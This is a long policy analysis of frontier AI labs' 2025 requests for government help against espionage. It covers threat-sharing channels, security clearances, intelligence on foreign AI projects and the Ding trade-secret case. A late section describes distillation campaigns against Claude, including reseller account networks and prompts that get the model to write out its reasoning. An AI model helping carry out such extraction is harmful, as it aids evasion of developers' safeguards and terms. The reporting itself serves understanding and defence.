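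The labs' status as "critical infrastructure" is also unclear. AI is not one of the 16 sectors the government recognizes. Companies in a recognized sector can get free federal services, including tailored, real-time threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The article covers a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed a new sector that would include model weights, data centers and chips and be led by CISA. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that frontier models will eventually get this status, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. He also expected a bureaucratic fight over who would lead.

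The information technology sector already has an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and its managers saw no need for another. *IT-ISAC's Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody creates an ISAC for each tool. It adds that the government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through existing processes for sensitive material. This is a good argument against an ISAC for attacks that use AI, but a weaker one against a channel for the labs, which are a small group of targets with an unusual asset to protect. Even so, the labs could form a subgroup of the existing ISAC, which would cost less than creating a new one.

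### One warning by three routes

Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to the computers of a hacking group that works for a foreign government. It sees that the group has the password of a contractor who maintains a frontier lab's build servers, the machines that turn source code into the programs the lab runs. Someone who controls these servers can hide malicious code in a program without changing its source code, as Russian hackers did to the software company SolarWinds, whose infected updates reached thousands of customers in 2020. The group might choose a program that handles the lab's model weights.

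Under existing practice, an NSA analyst writes a classified report. Such reports normally hide the names of American companies, so an official has to approve naming the lab to the people who will warn it. The NSA then decides what it can release. If the warning mentions the contractor's password, the hackers may notice that the lab has changed it and start looking for the leak. The NSA may therefore approve only a general warning about build servers and two internet addresses. An FBI agent calls the lab's security chief, who has engineers search the logs. If the lab has an employee with the right clearance, the agency may brief that employee more fully. Other labs that use the same contractor may hear nothing.

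The AI-ISAC would help those other labs. Homeland Security would give it the two addresses and the warning about build servers, and the ISAC would send them to every member without naming the target. A second lab might then find that the same hackers had already reached its network. But the message would also go to banks and utilities, which would give the NSA a reason to release even less. The targeted lab would still need the phone call from the FBI. The AI-ISAC's membership and rules are not settled, and it might work better if, for example, it had a small group for developers.

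In Anthropic's design, the lab would have a cleared contact and an agreed way of reaching the NSA. The agency could tell this person about the contractor and explain why the lab should not simply change the password. They could agree on a response, such as replacing every contractor's password at once and calling it routine. The lab could send back what it found in its logs. Another lab might report over the same system that someone had asked its model to write code for tampering with that brand of build server, and the agency could then connect the two reports. The remaining labs would receive the addresses over the unclassified channel.

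Most of the gain from a classified channel comes from context and the ability to ask questions. Warnings would still need an unclassified version under Anthropic's design, because most of the engineers who have to fix the servers will lack clearances. How quickly warnings arrive would depend on details that Anthropic did not specify, such as which agency would run the channel and how soon it would have to pass on a warning. Anthropic also asked for faster clearances, without which few people at the labs could use the classified channel.

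### What existed by December 2026

On 3 February 2026, half a year after the plan, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov. He gave no launch date and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already set up. No launch had become public by early December, so the AI-ISAC had no known members.

Trump had meanwhile called for a different channel, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which frontier developers would deal with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). In July the White House announced a coordination group of leading AI developers and operators of essential services, according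 to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The president had told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department and the NSA to organize it, but not Homeland Security, which the plan had put in charge of the AI-ISAC. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the group includes developers of open models but did not name any members.

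The group shares information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models have found, so that its members can fix them without duplicating work. In it, the labs help warn others about software flaws, which is not the help against spies that they had requested from the government. The group does bring the labs into a regular arrangement with the NSA, which the government could also use to send them warnings.

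In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Washington Examiner reported. This gave the labs an obvious contact at the top of the Intelligence Community. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that on 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) found that CISA was absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that leaving it out could hamper work with infrastructure operators, whom CISA knows best.

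Individual labs have dealt with the intelligence agencies directly. In June 2026 an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with the agencies to test its Mythos model on sensitive government systems, and that the model found vulnerabilities within hours (Finley 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies and that lawmakers had called its AI strategy "ad-hoc". These contacts make it likely that some labs receive classified warnings, but neither the government nor the companies have described a regular briefing on threats to labs.

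The labs have also been hiring from US intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly recruited from the CIA. Former officers know how foreign services operate and whom to call in the government, but they no longer see new intelligence, so they cannot replace the channel that Anthropic wanted.

### Objections to a closer channel

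A lab may struggle to act on a classified warning. If the cleared security chief cannot tell engineers why they must rebuild a server over the weekend, they may put it off, and if they do rebuild it, the hackers may guess why. Agencies reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what a recipient may say. Even without such an agreement, a warning can help a security chief decide which of many weak points to fix first. The Internet Governance Project argues more broadly that government clearinghouses don't deliver timely information that defenders can use, and that Homeland Security's automated system for sharing indicators has long performed badly. This criticism applies more to a large clearinghouse than to a phone line between one agency and a handful of labs.

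Sharing intelligence with more recipients also raises the chance of a leak. Labs are targets, and a group that had broken into a lab's email could read the warnings about itself. The lab would need to receive them outside its network, on government equipment or in person. The government accepts a similar risk with defense contractors. It can also limit the damage from a leak by sending labs the attackers' methods and leaving out the source.

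A channel open to only a few companies could give them an advantage over other developers. Small developers also have weights and research to protect, and OpenAI's version would have tied intelligence to a partnership that also brought government contracts. The government could instead offer the classified channel to any developer above some level of capability and send unclassified warnings to all. It would need to publish the criteria, so the coordination group's secret membership is a poor precedent.

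Members that rely on the government for warnings may also find it harder to refuse its other requests. In the same month as the report of the Mythos tests, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, according to Finley. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an NSA effort that in some ways resembled a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic might prefer a contact that has no power over its releases, but the agencies with the best intelligence about hackers are also the ones most interested in what its models can do.

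Reports of misuse raise a different problem because they concern the labs' users. Millions of people tell chatbots about their health, work and politics, and a permanent channel to the intelligence agencies could let officials obtain such conversations without a warrant. The 2015 law requires companies to remove irrelevant personal information and limits what the government may do with the rest, but it doesn't cover misuse unrelated to cyberattacks. A lab can often describe the method, the type of request and the accounts' common features without handing over anyone's conversations. The government could limit the channel to such descriptions and require a court order for anything more. Anthropic's request did not include such a limit.

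## Security clearances for people and for companies

A classified channel helps a lab only if some of its staff are allowed to read what arrives. A personnel clearance lets one person see classified information up to a certain level. A facility clearance (FCL) lets a company access classified information and work on classified contracts. Despite its name, it depends more on the company's owners and managers than on its buildings. In their 2025 filings, Anthropic asked for faster personnel clearances and OpenAI asked for faster facility clearances.

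### Why the two companies asked

In one line of its list on lab security, Anthropic asked the government to expedite clearances for industry professionals "to aid collaboration". It did not say what the collaboration would involve, but the three lines above are about exchanging threat intelligence with the Intelligence Community, monitoring foreign AI projects together, and making those projects a top intelligence priority. A few cleared people at each lab would be enough for this. If eight labs each wanted five, the government would have forty cases to expedite, compared with the roughly two million background investigations it runs each year.

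On the last page of its proposals, after offering to build custom models for national security agencies, OpenAI asked the government to speed up facility clearances for labs "committed to supporting national security". The models would learn from classified data and do work with no commercial market, such as satellite image analysis or classified nuclear tasks. Lehane wrote that labs need facility clearances to work on such projects directly and that getting one "can take a year or longer". The agencies would get models that might not otherwise be built, but OpenAI was also asking for help in entering a market. A clearance could have helped it sell ordinary products too, because Lehane suggested counting one toward faster federal authorization of cloud services.

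Google did not ask for security clearances for people or for companies, presumably because it already had what it needed. It asked only for faster authorization of its cloud and AI products.

OpenAI's request would have done little for Anthropic's purpose. The rules that come with a facility clearance protect classified information and the computers that hold it, not the weights of a commercial model on a lab's ordinary servers. Engineers cleared for a Pentagon contract also have no right to see intelligence about hackers, since clearance holders may read only what their work requires.

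### How a person gets a clearance

1. A sponsor certifies that the person needs classified information for a particular job. The sponsor is a federal agency or a company that already has a facility clearance. Nobody can apply on their own.
2. The applicant, who must be a US citizen, fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
3. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.
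4. An official weighs the findings against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence and financial trouble, and decides.
5. The new holder signs a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information. The most sensitive intelligence requires further approval.

The first step is the hardest for a lab without classified contracts, but the lab may be able to avoid it through the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors clearances for people who protect power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. These people can read classified material on government premises, so their employers don't need facility clearances. In his 2013 order on cybersecurity, President Obama told the department to speed up these clearances, which is nearly what Anthropic wanted for labs. AI is not a recognized critical infrastructure sector, so a lab would have to qualify through another one, such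 as information technology.

According to DCSA, the fastest 90% of new clearance cases in 2024 took about eight months for Top Secret and about four and a half for Secret. A 2004 law set a goal of 60 days. Agencies can grant interim clearances sooner, but these don't give all the access that a full clearance does. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI study of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, lists slow clearances as one of four critical barriers.

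Background checks may be getting faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is trying to have AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a human. That would shorten the third step, but applicants would still need a sponsor, and an official would still have to make the final decision.

### How a company gets a clearance

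Companies obtain facility clearances under the National Industrial Security Program, which has governed classified work in private industry since 1993. DCSA runs the program for the Defense Department and most other agencies.

A company, too, needs a sponsor, either an agency that wants to give it classified work or a cleared contractor that wants to hire it. This can trap a newcomer, which may need a clearance to win the customer that would sponsor it. A sponsored company must then show that it operates under US law and has a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all get personnel clearances at the level the company wants. It must also sign an agreement to follow the program's rules, which require it to train staff, report suspicious contacts and admit government inspectors.

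DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to disclose, for example, whether a foreign investor holds 5% or more of its shares, whether any directors are not US citizens, and how much of its income and debt is foreign. Foreign ties do not rule out a clearance. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work may be enough. If the investor can appoint a director, the government usually wants a formal agreement and outside directors it has approved. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to transfer its voting rights to Americans who hold clearances.

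This review matters to frontier developers because they raise so much money abroad. At the end of 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank owned about a tenth of OpenAI. Japan is an ally, so that stake is manageable, but negotiating safeguards takes time. Clearing executives also takes time, and a Top Secret clearance could take eight months. Lehane's "a year or longer" is therefore plausible, though companies with simple ownership and executives who already have clearances can expect a shorter wait.

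### A warning for a team with foreign members

Return to the NSA's warning about the stolen contractor's password. The classified version mentions the password, while the unclassified one gives only general advice about build servers and two internet addresses. Suppose the lab's security team includes these four people:

| Person | Status | Classified warning | Unclassified version |
|---|---|---|---|
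| Security chief | US citizen with a clearance | Can read it on government premises | Yes |
| Deputy | US citizen, application pending | No | Yes |
| Head of build servers | Indian citizen, permanent US resident | No, and cannot apply | Yes |
| Log analyst | British citizen | No, unless the US releases it to British officials who then brief the analyst | Yes |

Non-citizens with rare skills that a government contract urgently needs can qualify for an exception. It does not cover access to intelligence, so it would not help a non-citizen who runs a lab's build servers.

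The chief may repeat only the unclassified version, but can still order staff to replace every contractor's password that night and search the logs for the two addresses, because that order reveals little. The head of build servers may object that this will delay a release and ask whether the threat is real. The chief can answer that the precaution is worth the delay, but cannot say that one contractor's password was stolen or explain why the order covers every contractor.

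If the analyst then finds a login from one of the addresses, the whole team can discuss the logs and the chief can take them to the NSA, because they belong to the lab and are not classified. But if the chief writes in the team's chat that the login must have used the stolen password, that message discloses classified information, and the government may insist on wiping the computers that received it.

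The deputy is a US citizen but has no clearance, and so knows no more that night than the two foreign colleagues do. Unlike them, the deputy can be cleared in time for the next warning. The lab would do better to clear an American engineer who understands the build servers, because the chief currently has nobody to ask whether the NSA's information makes technical sense. If all the lab's experts on those servers are foreign, the chief will have to judge alone or ask the NSA to release more.

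### What the government did

None of the AI Action Plan's three pillars includes a measure on clearances for industry. The nearest provision in AGORA's copy has the Defense Department, Homeland Security and other agencies work with leading developers on protection from hackers and insider threats. An agency could sponsor clearances as part of that work, but the plan does not require this. The plan also calls for high-security data centers and more classified computing for agencies, which would create more work for cleared companies without making it easier for companies to get cleared.

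Trump came closer a year later with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, help with "personnel vetting" and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The memorandum does not mention clearances or require the agencies to publish anything about the partnerships.

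If the government helps a lab check an employee's foreign ties, the lab learns whether to trust that person with its own secrets. Unlike a clearance, this vetting doesn't make the employee eligible for access to government secrets. It would still be useful, partly because of California law. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that employers in the state who hire an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report, which is awkward if the report is about suspected spying. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation.

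Labs had a new reason to want cleared staff after another June measure. The executive order of 2 June gave the NSA 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their hacking abilities, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Because the process is classified, a developer with no cleared employees could hardly dispute the result.

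### Which labs have clearances

The government does not publish a list of companies with facility clearances, and it bars them from using their clearance for advertising, so outsiders have to infer which companies have one.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI has a facility clearance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published in February, announced that the company would deploy its models on classified Pentagon systems, with cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, sought a manager to run the company's programs for handling the most sensitive intelligence and other tightly restricted projects. The listed duties include secure rooms, government inspections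 and the form that agencies attach to classified contracts. A company without a facility clearance would have little use for such a manager. OpenAI appears to have got what it asked for in 2025, though its request may not have been the reason.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run classified cloud services, which require clearances. It is less clear whether Anthropic holds a facility clearance. The NSA uses its Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, and Anthropic had an earlier agreement for classified deployment. But use of a model on classified networks does not prove that its developer holds a facility clearance, because the developer can go through a cleared partner, as Anthropic did in 2024 with the defense software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud.

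Labs can also hire people who have held clearances. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). A former official whose clearance is recent can often regain access without a new investigation, but still needs a sponsor.

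### What labs might lose

The government can take clearances away, which gives it power over anyone who depends on them. In April 2025, a month after the filings, Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of employees at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs. As head of CISA, Krebs had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the damage was small. A lab that relied on two or three cleared people to receive warnings would suffer more.

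Contracts add to this power. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. One policy is that no company may have the ability to disable or restrict, without the government's approval, an AI system the military depends on. Breaking Defense saw the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. But a company with no classified work left can lose its facility clearance, so a lab should not have to depend on one to receive warnings. If Homeland Security sponsored clearances for a few of a lab's defenders, those clearances would survive the end of a contract, though not an order like the one against SentinelOne.

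OpenAI has argued that clearances also give a lab some power over the government. Its cleared staff can see how the Pentagon uses its models and whether it respects the company's ban on using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. This is an advantage over a company that never sees how its model is used. But cleared staff could not publicly describe a violation if the details were classified, so the public would have to trust OpenAI to act.

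The bigger danger for labs is that the clearances they requested become a requirement. In early December 2026, the NSA was considering rules that could require clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and let the agency see significant code-breaking findings first, according to a Reuters report that relied on two unnamed sources and was summarized in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. It was unclear whether the proposals would become formal rules. Industry leaders and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

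Such a rule would shut most foreign researchers out of the work. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are citizens and could get clearances, but many are not. The June 2026 order to keep foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models briefly had a similar effect. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

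Anthropic's 2025 request doesn't require labs to exclude foreign researchers. Five cleared people at a lab could receive warnings while hundreds of foreign colleagues continue their research. For access to the lab's own secrets, Just Security recommends graded vetting based on a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality. Most employees would need only basic checks, those working with unreleased models a closer review, and the few who can move raw weights the strictest scrutiny. However, a government worried about spies may find a citizenship rule simpler to enforce.

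Clearances also favor large companies. The government pays for the investigations, but a company with classified work has to pay for secure rooms and specialist staff. OpenAI's advertisement offers $158,000 to $225,000 a year, plus equity, for one manager. A startup with forty employees may also have no agency willing to sponsor it. Clearing individual employees is much cheaper, because one person can read warnings in a government office. If Homeland Security sponsored at least one person at every developer above a published level of capability, small labs would get the same warnings as OpenAI, though they would still be at a disadvantage in bidding for classified contracts.

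## Government help against state espionage

Intelligence agencies can warn cleared staff only about threats they have found. They cannot watch everything, so they rank their subjects, and those near the bottom get few analysts and intercepts. Anthropic wanted them to rank foreign AI development near the top and to track it with help from the labs and America's closest allies.

### Watching rival AI projects

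Anthropic asked the administration to make "collection and analysis of adversarial AI development" a top intelligence priority, to provide strategic warning and support export controls. Strategic warning means learning that a rival is close to a dangerous AI capability early enough to respond. This is different from learning of a specific threat to a lab, such as a stolen contractor password.

The Director of National Intelligence keeps a ranked list of subjects, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, based on the president's priorities. Agencies consult it when they decide whose communications to intercept and where to recruit spies. Granting the request to rank Chinese AI labs higher would move people and equipment away from other subjects, even if it needed no new money.

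Anthropic also asked for "systematic collaboration" between frontier developers and the intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes partners, to monitor what adversaries can do. The Five Eyes are the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intercepted communications.

Suppose the NSA learns that a Chinese developer has rented 30,000 chips in Malaysia for three months, and overhears its engineers complaining that a training run keeps collapsing. An analyst may not know whether this matters. Someone who has trained frontier models could estimate how strong the finished model would be and whether the problem is likely to take a week or a year to fix. British or Australian intercepts might provide missing details.

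None of this stops a thief from copying weights, but it could help a lab indirectly, because knowing what a rival lacks suggests what spies from the rival's government will look for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, made a request closer to a lab's own needs in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). It asked the agencies to treat foreign governments' efforts to target the AI industry as a priority. OpenAI and Google requested neither kind of priority, and neither mentioned joint monitoring with allies.

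Anthropic's version is awkward because the labs compete with the companies they would help to watch. In a 2022 order on signals intelligence, President Biden barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. An engineer who helps an analyst understand DeepSeek's failed training run learns which method failed and takes that knowledge back to the lab. Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls, so its staff would help write assessments that the company wanted the government to use to support those controls. Agencies could avoid much of this by hiring such engineers outright, and the AI Action Plan recommended that they recruit leading AI researchers.

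### The plan's two clauses

The White House adopted part of the first request. In AGORA's copy of the plan, agencies are to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. The action names the Intelligence Community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP. It does not make the subject a top priority, and it includes neither the labs nor the Five Eyes. It is also oddly placed in the plan, next to an action on comparing how quickly countries' militaries adopt AI.

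The section closest to the companies' worries about theft is "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". It opens by stating that it is essential to address security risks to American AI companies, as well as "talent, intellectual property, and systems". Its only recommended action is for the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members of the IC" to work with leading American developers so that the private sector can protect its innovations from hackers, insider threats and other risks.

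The action adds insider threats, which Anthropic's eight recommendations on lab security do not mention. But it sets no deadline or budget, requires no specific product from any agency, and leaves open which developers count as leading. It is "Led by" three organizations and an open-ended group, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible, whereas the White House put Homeland Security in charge of the AI-ISAC. The list omits the Justice Department, which prosecutes spies, though its FBI could join as a member of the Intelligence Community.

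The wording also makes companies responsible for protecting themselves, while agencies "enable" them to do so. This falls short of Anthropic's request that the government "partner with industry leaders to substantially enhance security protocols".

### Two thefts of research secrets

How much government help the labs need depends partly on what spies have done to them. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

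The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but did not contain model weights. Ding was meanwhile discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers said of the documents that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

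In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such proof and upheld the others (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). Ding is appealing.

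The State Department then used a law with a lower threshold, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government was behind it. On 19 October the department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing startup investor MiraclePlus and three related funds and partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in them.

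The most visible sign of Ding's link to the Chinese state was his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, made in late 2023, months after he had finished uploading the files. A tip from an agency that watched such programs might have prevented his last step, downloading the files to his own computer that December. Stopping him earlier would have required noticing the uploads, which Google was in a better position to do than the FBI.

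The other case is a break-in at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. OpenAI later fired him, and he said the dismissal was political, which the company denied.

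OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it reached its conclusion without asking the agencies that track foreign hacking groups. A regular channel would have made asking easier, but only if OpenAI had wanted to ask. The public record is also a poor guide to the danger. Outsiders learned of the break-in more than a year later, from a newspaper, and a competent state service would leave fewer traces than this hacker did. Still, neither this case nor the Ding case proves that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model. Prosecutors presented the Ding case as state espionage, but it ended as an ordinary theft of trade secrets.

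### Security guidance from the NSA

While the agencies were considering the White House's clause, Congress worked on a plan to protect AI from foreign theft. In June 2025 four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version that November, FedScoop reported. Neither bill passed on its own, but Congress included a shorter version in the annual defense act, and it became law on 18 December 2025 as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

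Under Section 6601, the NSA's director must develop guidance on defending AI from theft by nation-states. This involves three tasks:

1. Find the vulnerabilities of advanced AI, above all those that expose it to theft or sabotage by a state.
2. Identify which parts of the supply chain or the development process would help an adversary that got hold of them.
3. Set out strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks by state hackers.

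The director may work with willing companies and give them computing resources. For this one job, the law made a single agency responsible, which the plan's clause had not done, but it set no deadline. The Senate bill would have required progress reports to Congress, according to AGORA's summary of the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, but Section 6601 does not. The director must publish the guidance but may classify it and choose who receives it. The NSA could meet its obligation with a secret document for a few labs, and outsiders would not know whether it was late.

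The law also leaves out the most ambitious part of the playbook. Its drafters had wanted the NSA to work out which levels of security would need substantial government involvement in building or overseeing advanced AI, and to sketch a project inside a secure government facility. ClearanceJobs compared that part to a security officer's checklist, with items on model weights, insider threats and clearances, none of which Section 6601 mentions.

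### Copying a model by asking it questions

The newest accusations, from 2026, concern distillation, a way of taking a model's abilities without breaking into anything. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model learns the method along with the result. The developer can also use the stronger model in reinforcement learning, to score each of its own model's attempts against a list of criteria. The developer never gets the stronger model's weights, so its copy is imperfect and is best at whatever the developer asked about.

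Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
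|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the Chinese developers bought access from resellers, whose networks open accounts in bulk and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

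OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month in a letter to the House committee on China, according to Defense One (2026). In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as DeepSeek. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it.

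DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could not have replaced the bulk of its training, though they could have mattered a great deal in the final stages, where developers use far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about ten thousand times as many. Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude, however, and the distillers used other American models too.

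Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the list may describe the updates, but the R1 that alarmed Washington came out in January and cannot have learned from GPT-5. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These inconsistencies matter because the agencies published little of the intelligence behind their conclusions, but they do not refute the main charge, which also rests on evidence from the companies' own logs.

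### Would the 2025 requests have helped?

Most of Anthropic's eight recommendations are meant to keep intruders out, but someone distilling a model gets access as a customer and needs only its answers. Encrypting the weights while the model runs or strengthening data centers therefore doesn't prevent distillation.

Three of the requests would have helped somewhat. Anthropic wanted its channel to the intelligence agencies to carry reports of misuse as well as hacking, which would cover fraudulent accounts that trace back to a Chinese lab. Google asked for more threat sharing, including on attackers' use of AI, which might have covered them too. Anthropic also wanted the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects and follow it jointly with the labs. That intelligence could show which Chinese models had learned from American ones. The September advisory is roughly what such work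 would produce. It came eighteen months after Anthropic's filing and more than six months after the company published its own findings. Only American agencies produced it, although they called for a response that included allied nations.

Anthropic's filing did not mention the measures that would most directly address distillation, such as penalties for the companies that do it or legal protection for labs that share information about suspicious customers. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information may not protect this sharing, because buying access through a reseller is not obviously a cyberattack.

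The government took up both ideas in 2026. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, sent agencies a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* 43 to 0. The bill would have the government assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). A separate bipartisan bill would let labs share information on distillation and other security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

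The theft bill was still pending in July, when the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) endorsed its aim but criticized its wording. The think tank agreed that existing hacking and trade secret laws were probably too weak against state-backed campaigns. But the bill's definition of an attack relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which companies write themselves. If a developer banned outside testing of its model, a foreign academic's experiment could in principle count as an attack.

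A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead called the April memorandum part of "a new round of technology controls". Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that by September China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models. Martindale also pointed out that developers can buy other people's conversations with American models from third parties. That is much harder to stop than a direct campaign, since the lab sees only ordinary customers.

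### How far the government should go

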